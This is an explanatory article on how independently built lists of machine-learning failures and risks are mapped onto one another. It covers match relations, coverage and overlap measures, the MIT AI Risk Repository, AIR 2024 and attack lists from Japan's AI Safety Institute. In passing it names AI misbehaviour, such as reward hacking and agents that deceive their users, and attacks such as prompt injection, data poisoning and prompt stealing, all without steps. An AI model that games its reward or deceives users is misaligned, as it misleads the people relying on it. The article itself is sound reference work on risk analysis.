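# Comparing independently built lists of machine-learning failures and hazards entry by entry

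## What mapping one failure list onto another involves

A failure list is a published catalogue of ways machine-learning systems can go wrong or cause harm. Universities, technology companies, security groups and standards bodies have each compiled their own. Many of these lists are taxonomies, which sort entries into categories, usually on several levels. The lists differ in length, wording and arrangement, but much of their content looks alike. For example, one body uses "hallucination" for what another calls "confabulation". A mapping records which entries on one list correspond to which entries on another, and how closely. Standards bodies usually call this a crosswalk.

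Readers can draw different conclusions from the number of matches between lists, and each conclusion depends on how someone mapped the entries. If two lists share only some of their entries, a reader may infer that both have gaps. If many lists agree, a reader may infer that their compilers have found the main failures. A more sceptical reader may suspect that the number of matches mostly reflects how the compilers worded and divided their entries.

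### What failure lists are for

The practice is older than machine learning. In the mid-twentieth century, reliability engineers developed failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to study malfunctions in military equipment. The engineer goes through a system component by component and fills in a worksheet. For a relay, an electrically operated switch, the worksheet might list two failure modes, failing to open on command and failing to close. Next to each, the engineer writes the possible causes, such as corrosion or contacts welded together by an abnormal current, and then the effect on the rest of the system. Some versions also score each failure so that the team can deal with the worst ones first.

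All of this work starts from the column of failure modes. If a failure is missing from that column, nobody looks for its causes, scores it or designs a remedy. Engineers therefore like to begin from an existing list of known failures, and the completeness of that list matters.

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) is an early list of this kind, compiled at Microsoft and Harvard. Researchers had published more than 200 papers in two years on attacks against machine-learning systems, and practitioners could not keep up. The paper lists 11 intentional failures, in which an attacker sets out to subvert the system, for example by contaminating its training process (data poisoning). It also lists 6 unintended failures, such as reward hacking, where a system that learns by trial and error exploits a mismatch between the reward its designers specified and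 the result they wanted.

Microsoft used the list much as an FMEA team would. It changed its development process to give engineers building machine-learning systems a threat model to work through before deployment, and to give its security staff a standard way to classify the weaknesses they found. Siva Kumar and colleagues warned that the list might be incomplete and promised to extend it. The list has no entry for a model that makes up facts, a failure that drew wide attention only with later language models.

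### Failure mode, hazard, risk and harm

Safety engineers distinguish between hazards, failure modes, harms and risks, which people often confuse in everyday speech. Suppose a hospital runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, and its training data contain outdated dosages. The outdated dosages are a hazard, meaning a source or situation with the potential to cause harm. Giving a wrong dose is a failure mode, meaning a particular way in which a component or system stops doing what it should. If a patient takes that dose and falls ill, the illness is the harm. Risk is a judgement about the whole chain, and usually combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be.

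Official definitions of risk do not fully agree. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them. The European Union's AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and focuses on health, safety and fundamental rights. The international vocabulary standard ISO 31073 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good effects as well as bad ones and focuses on an organisation's aims. An event that injures a member of the public without disrupting the company's plans fits the AI Act's definition more easily than ISO 31073's.

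Compilers of failure lists often mix the four ideas. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025) describes risks as "unacceptable harms", which merges two of them. IBM's AI Risk Atlas lists entries of nearly every kind as risks. "Data bias" is a hazard in the training material, "hallucination" is a failure mode, "impact on jobs" is a harm to society, and "incorrect risk testing" is a mistake by the people who evaluate the model. Similarly, one of the six unintended failures on Microsoft's list is "incomplete testing", an omission by developers that lets other failures through.

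Lists are harder to compare when they mix causes with results. Two compilers may have had the same chain of events in mind, but one recorded its cause and the other its result. The mapper then has to decide whether those entries match.

### The steps of a mapping

The first step is to decide what counts as an entry and which edition of each list to use. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's list as a hierarchy with four categories based on where a risk originates, then "dimensions" such as fairness or robustness, then individual risks. A mapper could compare lists at any of these levels and would get a different result at each. Entries can also change between editions. The security organisation OWASP publishes a top ten of weaknesses in applications built on language models. The ninth entry was "Overreliance" in version 1.1 but is "Misinformation" in the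 2025 list (TrustAtlas, *LLM09*).

A mapping runs in one direction. The mapper takes each entry on a starting list and looks for a counterpart on a target list. This identifies the starting entries that have no counterpart, but not necessarily the target entries that have none, because the mapper doesn't check those one by one. Finding both sets requires checking in both directions.

The third step, judging the pairs, takes most of the work. IBM's list had 67 entries when the company wrote *Preparing taxonomy mappings*, a guide to linking new lists to it. Comparing those entries with a top-ten list produces 670 possible pairs. Most are plainly unrelated, but the rest require reading both definitions closely. Mapping Commons' *How to pick the right mapping predicates*, a guide from the project that maintains a common format for mappings, advises the mapper to work out what the compilers of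 each list meant by a term, and to ask them if necessary. It estimates that a careful manual judgement takes 10 to 30 minutes per mapping, sometimes more, while a quick check of a match proposed by software takes 10 to 100 seconds.

Mappers turn to software because of that difference in effort. IBM offers two automatic methods. One searches numerical representations of the entries' texts for similar meanings, and the other asks a language model whether two risks might be related. IBM calls both methods experimental and says human verification of their output is essential.

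After judging a pair, the mapper records the kind of correspondence, and only then does anybody count.

### Match relations and the format that stores them

Most formal mappings use a small set of match relations, because a plain "yes" or "no" would lose much of what the mapper has learned. The most common set comes from the Simple Knowledge Organization System (SKOS), a vocabulary for describing how concepts relate. Except for the last row, the examples below are links from AI Atlas Nexus, IBM's open-source collection of linked lists, and appear in IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart*.

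| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Both entries refer to the same thing | IBM's "Impact on the environment" to NIST's "Environmental impacts" |
| Close | They refer to roughly the same thing | IBM's "Toxic output" to NIST's "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content" |
| Broader | The target entry is wider than the starting entry | IBM's "Evasion attack" to NIST's "Information security" |
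| Narrower | The target entry is more specific | NIST's "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content" to IBM's "Harmful code generation" |
| Related | The entries have some other connection | IBM's "Toxic output" to "Violent Crimes" in the AILuminate safety benchmark |
| None | The starting entry has no counterpart | |

NIST is the United States National Institute of Standards and Technology. "Broader" and "narrower" describe the same relation from opposite ends, so a mapper who reverses the direction has to swap them. The "narrower" example also illustrates how much judgement goes into these records. IBM defines harmful code as code that causes harm or unintentionally affects other systems, and it takes a somewhat generous reading to count that as a kind of violent or hateful content.

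Two of the relations, "close" and "related", cause particular trouble. Mapping Commons calls "close" a hazy category and recommends avoiding it, because a mapper who takes it literally could apply it to most pairs. The format's specification uses "related" for any unspecified association, but the Mapping Commons guide reserves it for direct analogues of a different category, such as an apple and an apple tree, or a disease and its visible signs.

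IBM's files use the loose sense. They also include categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large collection of risks from other lists. One category, "Post-deployment", covers risks that arise after a model's release, and about forty IBM entries have a "related" link to it. Those links are useful for sorting, but they hardly show that MIT and IBM identified the same forty failures.

IBM keeps its mappings in SSSOM, a format that Matentzoglu, Balhoff and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)*. They designed it largely for biology and medicine, where databases give the same gene or disease different identifiers and a wrong link can contribute to a wrong diagnosis. An SSSOM file is a plain table with one row for each mapping. In the original version, every row needs a starting entry (the "subject"), a target entry (the "object"), the relation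 between them (the "predicate") and the method used to find the match. Further columns can hold the author, reviewer, date and level of confidence. A sample row in IBM's guide has "Violent Crimes" as its subject, "related match" as its predicate and IBM's "Harmful output" as its object, with a note that a person made the link by hand.

Matentzoglu and colleagues wanted SSSOM to replace the bare two-column table, which pairs up terms and records nothing else. If a pair is missing from such a table, the reader cannot tell whether the mapper rejected it or never considered it. Anyone who counts the missing pairs as gaps will then count unfinished work along with real differences. SSSOM lets mappers record rejections explicitly, but this helps only if they do so.

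The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), a crosswalk from NIST's AI framework to a catalogue of security controls, uses a different vocabulary from SKOS. Its relations include "subset of" and "intersects with", and each link has a number for its strength. "Intersects with" is useful because SKOS has no precise term for two entries that share some content while each has something the other lacks.

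### One entry in IBM's list

The hallucination entry in the AI Risk Atlas shows why the relation matters. Bagehorn and colleagues define hallucination as generating content that is inaccurate or untruthful with respect to the model's training data or input. Under "Related Risks", the entry links to "Confabulation" in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and to "Overreliance" in version 1.1 of the OWASP list, and the two links look alike on the page.

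The link to NIST joins near-synonyms. LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)* gives "confabulation" as another name for the same behaviour, and a mapper could defend labelling the match either "exact" or "close". Overreliance differs from hallucination in that it is the user's behaviour rather than the model's. IBM lists it separately, under "Over- or under-reliance", and defines the "over" half as a person trusting a model too much and accepting output that is likely to be wrong.

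The two often occur together. IBM illustrates hallucination with the example of a lawyer who filed a court brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer had asked the chatbot whether the cases were fake and accepted its answer that they were real without checking further. The model failed by inventing the cases, and the lawyer failed by not checking them. Either failure could have happened without the other. A careful lawyer would have caught the fake cases, and a careless one might have relied too heavily on advice that was merely incomplete.

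Under the stricter guidance of Mapping Commons, then, the OWASP link is "related", because it directly connects two entries of different categories. The link still helps a company looking for remedies, since teaching users to check what they receive reduces the damage from hallucination. A researcher checking whether version 1.1 of the OWASP list covered hallucination would conclude that it did if every link counted as a match, but this link would not support that conclusion if only exact and close matches counted.

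### Coverage and overlap

Two measures turn a mapping into figures. Coverage is the share of one list's entries that have a counterpart on another:

coverage of A by B = (entries on A with a counterpart on B) ÷ (all entries on A)

It depends on the direction, so two lists have two coverage figures. Overlap treats the lists symmetrically. It is the number of shared entries divided by the number of different entries on both lists taken together, a ratio that statisticians call the Jaccard index. If A has *a* entries, B has *b*, and *m* of them match one to one, then

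overlap = *m* ÷ (*a* + *b* − *m*)

The subtraction keeps the shared entries from counting twice.

Take an invented list A with five entries and a list B with four:

| List A | Relation from A to B | List B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Exact | Confabulation |
| Leaked personal data | Close | Privacy breach |
| Prompt injection | Broader | Security attacks |
| Users trust output too much | Related | Confabulation |
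| Biased hiring decisions | None | |
| | None | Energy use |

"Confabulation" appears twice in the table but is a single entry on list B. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone manipulates the text given to a model so as to change its behaviour. The figures depend on which relations the analyst accepts as matches:

| Relations accepted | Coverage of A by B | Coverage of B by A | Overlap |
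|---|---|---|---|
| Exact and close | 2/5 = 40% | 2/4 = 50% | 2/7 = 29% |
| Also broader and narrower | 3/5 = 60% | 3/4 = 75% | 3/6 = 50% |
| Also related | 4/5 = 80% | 3/4 = 75% | No single value |

The lists are the same in every row, but coverage of A doubles from the first row to the last because the analyst accepts looser matches. In the last row, two entries on A share one counterpart on B, so there are four matched entries on A and three on B. The overlap formula assumes one-to-one matches, so it no longer gives a single answer. The analyst has to choose and state a convention, such as merging the two A entries into one.

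A difference in length also limits overlap, even when the longer list covers every entry on the shorter one. If each entry on a list of ten has its own exact match on a list of 67, coverage of the shorter list is 100%, but coverage of the longer list and overlap are both 10/67, or 15%. That is the highest overlap possible with one-to-one matches between lists of those lengths. A low overlap can therefore mean that a short list sits wholly inside a long one or that the two lists have little in common. Both coverage figures are needed to distinguish these cases.

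### Why IBM and NIST publish mappings

IBM built its mappings for practical use, not to produce such percentages. According to Bagehorn and colleagues, an organisation that has already classified its systems, tests and documents under an old list may want to adopt a new one, and without a mapping it would have to classify them again. *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as translating between lists, and from there to recommended remedies. By November 2025, IBM's software loaded 556 risk entries from its linked lists.

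A company that has tagged its chatbot with IBM's "Toxic output", for example, can follow the link to NIST's "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content". IBM's files list the codes of 30 actions from NIST's guidance under that entry, so the company can start on those actions without first working through NIST's list. According to IBM's *Concepts*, a company can also use the links to fill in the compliance questionnaires that organisations usually require before putting a model into production.

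NIST's interest in mappings comes from the same problem on a larger scale. Its *National OLIR Program* (2024) gives an overview of a scheme for publishing links between documents. It begins with the many requirements that national and international bodies impose on information technology. A firm subject to several of these needs to know where they overlap. For artificial intelligence, NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page collects mappings between the institute's AI Risk Management Framework and other standards or guidelines. NIST wrote a few of these, and others came from Microsoft, Japan's AI Safety Institute and official bodies in Singapore and South Korea. NIST staff check that a submission reflects the framework accurately, maps it to a freely available resource and is not an advertisement. The page also warns that a listing does not imply that "either resource comprehensively covers the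 contents of the other".

OWASP comes closer to talking about completeness. Its *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) connects 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, and OWASP suggests that organisations use it to assess "coverage gaps". Because the crosswalk links vulnerabilities to controls, such a gap most naturally means a known vulnerability for which a framework has no control, rather than a failure that a list's compilers never thought of.

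The purpose also affects which links a mapper should keep. A compliance officer loses only a few minutes by following a loose link that proves irrelevant, while a missing link may keep them from finding a useful remedy, so it makes sense to include loose links for that use. But in a count of shared failures, each loose link can count as much as an exact match.

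## The view that partial overlap exposes gaps in every list

If two competent teams list the ways the same kind of system can fail, and each finds real failures that the other left out, then both lists are incomplete. Comparing the two lists is enough to establish this without a complete list to check them against, and the problem becomes more worrying with each further list that shows the same pattern. If every published list lacks much of what the others contain, anyone who relies on just one will overlook known problems. The natural remedy is to merge the lists.

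Merging also seems worthwhile, since a missing entry is much worse for an engineer than a duplicate. Soroush Pour, who runs a company that tests AI systems for safety, argued in ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* that people with partial lists become much more likely to miss something "by simply not being aware of it".

### How the MIT team merged 74 documents

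Pour helped build the MIT AI Risk Repository, the most thorough merged list so far. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues extracted 1,725 entries from 74 documents that classify AI risks (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2026).

They began in April 2024 by searching Scopus, a database of academic papers, and seven preprint servers for texts that combined a term for AI, a term such as "taxonomy" or "framework", and a term such as "risk" or "hazard". Together with citation searches and suggestions from experts, this produced 17,288 records. Two of the researchers screened titles and abstracts with a program that used their decisions to move the records most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue. They stopped after 7,945 records, when the program was no longer turning up relevant ones, and never read the other 9,343.

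That shortcut nearly made them miss an important paper. Before starting, the team had picked four papers that any good search should find. Three turned up, but the program had placed the fourth several thousand records further down. The researchers switched to a different ranking model, which placed the missing paper in its first two records. They also checked for relevant records that they had wrongly rejected.

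The team read 91 documents in full and accepted 43. Experts, authors and members of the public suggested another 122 documents by December 2025, and 31 of those qualified. To qualify, a document had to propose a structured classification of AI risks that applied across several places and industries. The team excluded lists for a single sector, such as medicine, and anything not written in English.

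Five people copied out the risks in each document, keeping the original wording. They recorded both broad categories, such as "privacy risks", and the narrower ones inside them. The total of 1,725 therefore includes repeats of the same idea from different documents.

Slattery and colleagues sorted these entries using a method called best-fit framework synthesis. The researcher tries to place every entry in an existing taxonomy, then changes the taxonomy to make room for whatever does not fit. They started from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks, which had six broad areas. Many of the first 100 entries they tried concerned systems that were unsafe, unreliable or open to attack, and the taxonomy had no place for them. They added a seventh area for these problems, and new categories for competition between developers and for failures of governance.

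After sorting a second batch of 100 entries, the team reworded categories to cover more than language models. They also added AI welfare, the possibility that people mistreat AI systems capable of suffering. One researcher then sorted the remaining 577 entries collected by that stage. The team next separated AI systems that pursue their own goals from those that only have dangerous abilities. The current version has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains.

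The team placed 1,506 of the 1,725 entries, or 87%, in these subdomains. The rest gave too little detail or did not describe a risk. One document, for example, had an entry called "Governance - Regulation" that did not explain what could go wrong. The team kept changing the categories until the entries fitted, which made a high figure likely, so the 87% is weak evidence that the 24 subdomains cover the field well.

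### What the 74 documents leave out

The median document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains. The narrowest cover one, and the broadest covers 20. Only five subdomains appear in more than half of the documents. The table lists the most and least common subdomains.

| Subdomain | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% |
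| Compromise of privacy | 56% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 51% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 16% |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 16% |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% |

Multi-agent risks arise when several AI systems interact, for instance by colluding or passing errors from one to the next. Only five documents cover them, and only two cover AI welfare.

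Familiar lists have large gaps by this measure. IBM's AI Risk Atlas covers 16 subdomains, but none on competition between developers, AI systems that pursue their own goals, or multi-agent risks. NIST's list of risks from generative AI covers 10 subdomains. A company that used only one of these lists would have nothing prompting it to consider several subjects that other compilers included.

In the same data, two lists are enough to cover all 24 subdomains. A 2025 taxonomy of "systemic" risks by Risto Uuk and others covers 18, and IBM's list covers the other six, which include toxic content and false information. A company would therefore not need to combine 74 documents to put something under every heading.

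However, covering every subdomain is a low bar, because a single entry counts as coverage, no matter how narrow it is. The subdomain "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", for example, includes poisoned training data, stolen models, faulty software libraries and much else. A list that mentions only one of these gets the same credit as one that mentions them all.

A blank can also make a list look less complete than it is. NIST's list has an entry called "Information security", and IBM's mapping links evasion attacks, which fool a model with doctored input, to that entry. Yet Slattery and colleagues record nothing from NIST in the subdomain for attacks on AI systems. They put each entry in the one subdomain that suited it best, and a single coder usually made that choice. An entry that spans two subdomains therefore appears in only one of them, and the document seems to have a gap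 in the other.

### What company policies and laws covered in 2024

Most of the documents in the MIT collection are academic papers. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) draws instead on rules written by governments and companies. A team from several American universities and the company Virtue AI compiled it from eight government documents from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine companies that develop AI models. The company policies mostly set out what customers may not do with the models.

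The compilers read every line themselves, without language models, and merged rules that differed only in wording. OpenAI, for example, barred customers from providing tailored legal, medical or financial advice without a qualified professional's review. Google barred the unlicensed practice of various professions. The compilers treated the legal, medical and financial parts as shared risks and gave separate entries to accounting and government services, which only Google mentioned.

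This produced 314 detailed risks, which the compilers grouped into 45 categories, then 16, then 4. Advice of the kind OpenAI and Google restricted falls under "advice in heavily regulated industries" (one of the 45), which is part of "operational misuses" (one of the 16) and "system and operational risks" (one of the 4). The list contains fewer than 314 separate ideas, because the compilers made 132 of the entries by combining terms, such as pairing each kind of discriminatory activity with each of 20 characteristics like race, age and disability.

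To compare companies, the compilers used the 45 categories. A policy earned a full point for a category if it named specific risks there, half a point if it mentioned the subject only in general terms, and nothing otherwise. Coverage was then

coverage = (detailed categories + ½ × briefly mentioned categories) ÷ 45

A policy that covers 25 categories in detail and mentions 13 briefly would score 31.5 out of 45, or 70%. A policy that covers 31 in detail and mentions one briefly would get the same score, although it would omit 13 categories and the first policy would omit only seven.

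DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI all scored above 70%. Every company's policy covered harassment, privacy violations, sensitive data and general criminal activity, but the policies agreed less on the details. Together they listed 11 specific forms of harassment, such as bullying, threats and publishing someone's private information, though no company listed more than six.

Only Stability AI, which makes image generators, had a policy that specifically prohibited non-consensual nudity, and only OpenAI's updated policy covered efforts to deter people from voting. Together, the companies' policies covered more categories than the governments' documents, but none mentioned using AI to disempower workers, for instance through excessive surveillance, which the US executive order then in force did mention. This is good evidence for merging lists from different kinds of organisation.

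The government documents also differed from one another. The EU's and China's each covered 23 of the 45 categories. The compilers say the EU, the United States and China share seven categories, but they name ten, including automated decision-making, unfair market practices, discrimination and privacy violations. The EU's figure depends heavily on whether non-binding text is counted. Its 23 categories include risks that appear only in recitals, the passages that explain a law's purpose. The AI Act attaches mandatory requirements to only seven categories.

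These figures come from policies that the compilers collected in 2024 and that companies have since revised. Some policies had already changed by then. Between its 2023 and 2024 policies, OpenAI dropped its categories for depictions of violence and for military uses and added detail on political manipulation. Companies may since have closed some of the gaps the compilers found and opened others.

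### Three lists of attacks

The reasoning behind merging lists is easier to follow in a smaller comparison. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) list 11 main types of attack on AI systems in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute. They looked for each type in two established lists. One is NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which is separate from its list of generative AI risks. The other is ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI systems kept by the American research organisation MITRE.

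Most of the 11 types had counterparts on both lists. The table shows the ones that did not, including two subtypes of attacks that gather information about training data.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Counterpart in NIST | Counterpart in ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | Gets the system to run malicious code, for example by hiding it in a model file | None | Unsafe artifacts; inject payload |
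| Adversarial fine-tuning | Trains a finished model further so that it behaves harmfully | None | None |
| Attribute inference | Works out a hidden fact about a person in the training data | Reconstruction | None |
| Property inference | Works out a general fact about the training data, such as the share of women in it | Property inference | None |
| Prompt stealing | Recovers the instructions that produced an output | Data extraction | None |
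| Rowhammer | Accesses computer memory so rapidly that neighbouring data change | Model extraction | None |

NIST's list lacks two of these attacks and ATLAS lacks five. If a security team merged the two lists, only adversarial fine-tuning would still be missing, because ATLAS has code injection and NIST has four of the five attacks that ATLAS lacks. The team could not find this gap by comparing NIST with ATLAS, since neither includes that attack. Kiribuchi and colleagues found the gap because they added a third list to the comparison.

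Some of the other gaps are open to dispute. Kiribuchi and colleagues match their general heading for attacks that gather information about training data to an ATLAS entry on extracting information through a model's public interface. Attribute inference and property inference both come under that heading, so a mapper who accepted broader matches could say that ATLAS covers them, only less specifically. One of the NIST matches looks generous. It pairs Rowhammer, a way of tampering with memory, with model extraction, the theft of a model, which is one possible result of that tampering. A stricter mapper would probably have recorded a third gap in NIST's list.

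Kiribuchi and colleagues mapped only from their own 11 types, so their tables cannot show attacks that NIST or MITRE lists but they do not. They do not claim completeness and say a full survey of the latest attacks is outside their guide's scope.

### What merging cannot find

As the attack lists illustrate, comparing one list with a merged list shows only which entries the first lacks that another list has. It cannot reveal failures that every list omits. Merging can therefore prove that each original list is incomplete without showing that the merged list is complete.

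The first edition of the MIT repository had such a gap. MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, published that edition's subdomains in 2024. The list ends with AI welfare and has no entry for multi-agent risks, the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another. The team had already merged 43 documents, but none has an entry that Slattery and colleagues now place under multi-agent risks. The five documents that do cover these risks all date from 2024 or 2025, and the team added them later.

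The older documents are not at fault for omitting multi-agent risks, because compilers writing about chatbots in 2021 had less reason to worry about networks of AI agents than those writing in 2025. While 7% of documents cover these risks, the other 93% include some whose compilers left out a current problem and others written before many people had noticed it.

Merged lists are especially likely to miss a subject when their sources share a purpose. AIR 2024 drew on 24 documents and has 314 entries, yet it covers only 11 of MIT's 24 subdomains. It covers nothing in MIT's domains for misinformation and for unsafe or unreliable systems, largely because of which documents it merged. Most of the company documents list what customers may not do, and a rule for customers cannot usefully forbid the model to be unreliable. AIR 2024 also left out documents that discuss general problems such as hallucination,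 and the policies that companies use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Adding ten more companies' terms of use would probably not have filled these gaps.

Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *AIR-BENCH 2024*, found something similar in safety benchmarks, which are sets of test questions that measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. Of AIR 2024's 45 categories, HarmBench covered 12, HEx-PHI covered 23 and SALAD-Bench covered 32. SALAD-Bench merged eight earlier benchmarks but still left out 13 categories. All three benchmarks omitted several categories, including automated decision-making, such as letting a model decide who gets a loan. Regulators in the EU, the United States and China had all written about that risk. The benchmarks' builders had drawn on company policies and one another's work, so combining their benchmarks added little of what mainly concerned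 regulators.

Evidence from outside the literature can also expose what a merged list lacks. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) examines a list of remedies that accompanies the MIT repository of risks. MIT's researchers had collected 831 measures from 13 published frameworks and sorted them into four categories with 23 subcategories. The 2026 study had to add four categories and nine subcategories to cover what organisations had done after real AI incidents. Some of the 13 frameworks may have mentioned these additional measures in passing, and the measures may have been lost when MIT's researchers grouped the material. Even so, the result suggests that studying incidents can reveal omissions that comparing documents does not.

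### When an omission is a choice

Compilers often leave things out on purpose, but in the argument for merging, every missing entry counts as a weakness. Two of the 74 documents in the MIT repository, a report on multi-agent risks and a paper on how AI harms animals, cover only one subdomain each. Neither was meant to cover privacy or disinformation, so those omissions don't show how carefully the compilers worked. Such documents also lower the average coverage. If everyone wrote excellent lists on narrow subjects, the average would be low even though nobody had missed anything.

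A list may omit a failure because it falls outside the list's scope or because the compilers overlooked it. An oversight is stronger evidence of further gaps, since it shows that the compilers' method failed within the subject they had chosen. They may have missed other failures like it.

The company policies in AIR 2024 include plausible examples of both a deliberate omission and an oversight. Only Stability AI specifically prohibited non-consensual nudity. AIR 2024 points out that companies producing only language models are less likely to specify this risk, so the omission looks like a choice of scope. None of the policies had a rule against disempowering workers, which is harder to explain that way, because an employer could use a language model to monitor staff and these policies exist to restrict what customers do with models. AIR 2024 notes that people were already widely aware of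 the problem. The companies may still have left it out deliberately, perhaps because they did not want to limit what employers could do, but the policies alone don't show whether they did.

Some omissions come from disagreement about what counts as a risk. A compiler who believes that present AI systems cannot suffer may deliberately leave AI welfare off the list. Slattery and colleagues argue instead that the subject deserves attention until people can confidently rule out that advanced systems are sentient. Merging the lists would add the entry without resolving the dispute.

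The MIT AI Risk Repository also compares its subdomains with AGORA, a collection of AI governance documents such as laws and policies, and finds AI welfare and multi-agent risks among the least covered there too. Its website suggests that this may reflect how mature a topic is in policy debates, or whether technical and legal tools to address it exist. Legislators who know about a risk may have good reasons to wait before writing a rule about it.

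For someone choosing a list, a risk left out because it was beyond the list's scope can matter as much as one left out by mistake. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) compares 15 categories of risk from AI agents in the workplace with ten established classifications, including the MIT repository. Eight of the ten either treat deception as something people do with a model or leave it out, so they have no place for an agent that deceives its users. The paper concludes that the older classifications "were not designed to represent" the risks agents bring to workplaces. A company using agents still needs the missing entries, even if the compilers of those lists did nothing wrong.

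Additional coverage is also "not necessarily a good thing", as AIR 2024 warns. DeepSeek had the broadest coverage of any company and was the only one serving customers in the EU, the United States and China. Part of its breadth came from Chinese rules against content that "subverts state power" or damages "state interests", which AIR 2024 describes as censorship. A company elsewhere that copied those entries to close the gap would leave its customers with less freedom to criticise a government.

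The same problem affects the missing categories in the benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues found that all three benchmarks lacked both automated decision-making and "disrupting social order", a category that appears only in the Chinese policies and regulations among AIR 2024's sources. Each counts as one missing category out of 45. Most researchers outside China would want to add automated decision-making, but many would reject "disrupting social order".

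A merged list may not help its users decide what to do next, even if every entry belongs in it. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which describes a system for auditing AI, calls the MIT repository the most comprehensive recent effort, but says it does not show, or try to show, how to measure any of its risks. The paper describes this as the trade-off for being comprehensive. An auditor who needs to test a hiring system may find a short list with tests more useful than 1,725 entries without them.

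Merging can also hide an entry without deleting it. Slattery and colleagues placed the paper on harm to animals under "environmental harm", which they describe in terms of energy use, materials and carbon emissions. Anyone who searches the database can still find the entries. But the team also recommends the 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews, and an engineer who used them that way could tick off environmental harm after checking energy use, without thinking about animals.

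## The view that agreement among lists signals good coverage

Comparisons between failure lists show agreement as well as gaps. In the MIT repository, for instance, more than half of the documents cover discrimination, privacy, and cyberattacks and weapons, even though government offices, companies and academics wrote them for different purposes. Some readers find this reassuring because they think that if groups with different aims arrive at the same categories, those categories probably reflect the subject and not one group's habits.

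Suppose a seller of content filters, a researcher comparing models, and a lawyer drafting a company's terms of use each list the harmful things a chatbot might write. The seller may leave out harms that software cannot detect, the researcher those that are hard to score, and the lawyer those that carry no legal risk. If hate speech and encouragement of self-harm appear on all three lists, none of these individual priorities explains why they were included. If a fourth and a fifth person add nothing new, the lists may already cover most of the harms.

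### Convergent validity

Psychologists call this kind of reasoning convergent validity. When they have no true answer to check a method against, they test whether a different method gives the same result. For example, nobody can measure anxiety directly, so a researcher with a new anxiety questionnaire can compare its scores with ratings from clinicians who interviewed the same people. People may misreport their feelings on the questionnaire, and clinicians may misjudge the people they interview. Those errors have little in common, so if the scores and ratings rise and fall together, the most likely explanation is that both track anxiety.

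Failure lists pose the same difficulty, since nobody has a complete list of failures to check them against. As with the questionnaire and the interviews, agreement is informative only if the compilers tend to make different mistakes, because compilers who all overlook the same failure will still agree with one another.

Even when two methods make different mistakes, their agreement supports only what both measured. Two anxiety questionnaires could give closely matching scores although neither has questions about panic attacks, which is why psychologists check separately whether a questionnaire covers its whole subject. Similarly, the presence of hate speech on two lists is a good reason to think it belongs on such a list. To conclude that the lists also have good coverage, a reader has to assume that compilers who found the same categories would also have found any other important ones.

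### The MLCommons comparison with 17 taxonomies

A comparison published by MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic researchers that builds tests for AI systems, shows how much this assumption matters. In 2024, MLCommons released version 0.5 of a safety benchmark for chatbots as a trial of its approach. The benchmark's taxonomy had 13 hazard categories, but only seven of them had test prompts. An appendix to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) compares those seven with 17 other taxonomies.

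Ten of the 17 taxonomies came from safety filters, which screen text for harmful content, and the other seven came from research papers. The table has a row for each taxonomy and a column for each of the seven categories. Each cell gives the taxonomy's label for that category, or "None". The last column lists the taxonomy's remaining categories. Vidgen and colleagues based the matches on each taxonomy's documentation and did not grade them as exact, close or broader.

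About 80% of the cells contain a counterpart. All 17 taxonomies have one for violent crimes, and 16 have one for hate. Agreement is weaker on sex-related crimes, which six taxonomies omit, and on indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas and nuclear bombs, which at least six omit. Five taxonomies have counterparts for all seven categories. (The paper's summary gives four, but its counts add up to 16 taxonomies, not 17.) The poorest match, a filter from the company Writer, has counterparts only for hate and violent crimes.

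Some of the low scores come from short lists. Microsoft's Azure filter has four categories, and three of them match categories among the MLCommons seven. It therefore covers 43% of the seven MLCommons categories, while those seven cover 75% of the Azure list.

The high scores need more care, because the counterparts range from near-synonyms to labels that could include almost anything:

| MLCommons category | A specific counterpart | A broad counterpart |
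|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | "Terrorism, Organized Crime" | "Malicious use" |
| Non-violent crimes | "Scams & Fraud" | "Toxicity" |
| Sex-related crimes | "Sexual violence" | "Criminal planning" |
| Child sexual exploitation | "Child Grooming" | "Illegal Activities" |
| Indiscriminate weapons | "Chemical & Biological Weapons/Drugs" | "Physical harm" |
| Suicide and self-harm | "Suicide & Self-harm" | "General Harm" |
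| Hate | "Hate Speech" | "Offensiveness" |

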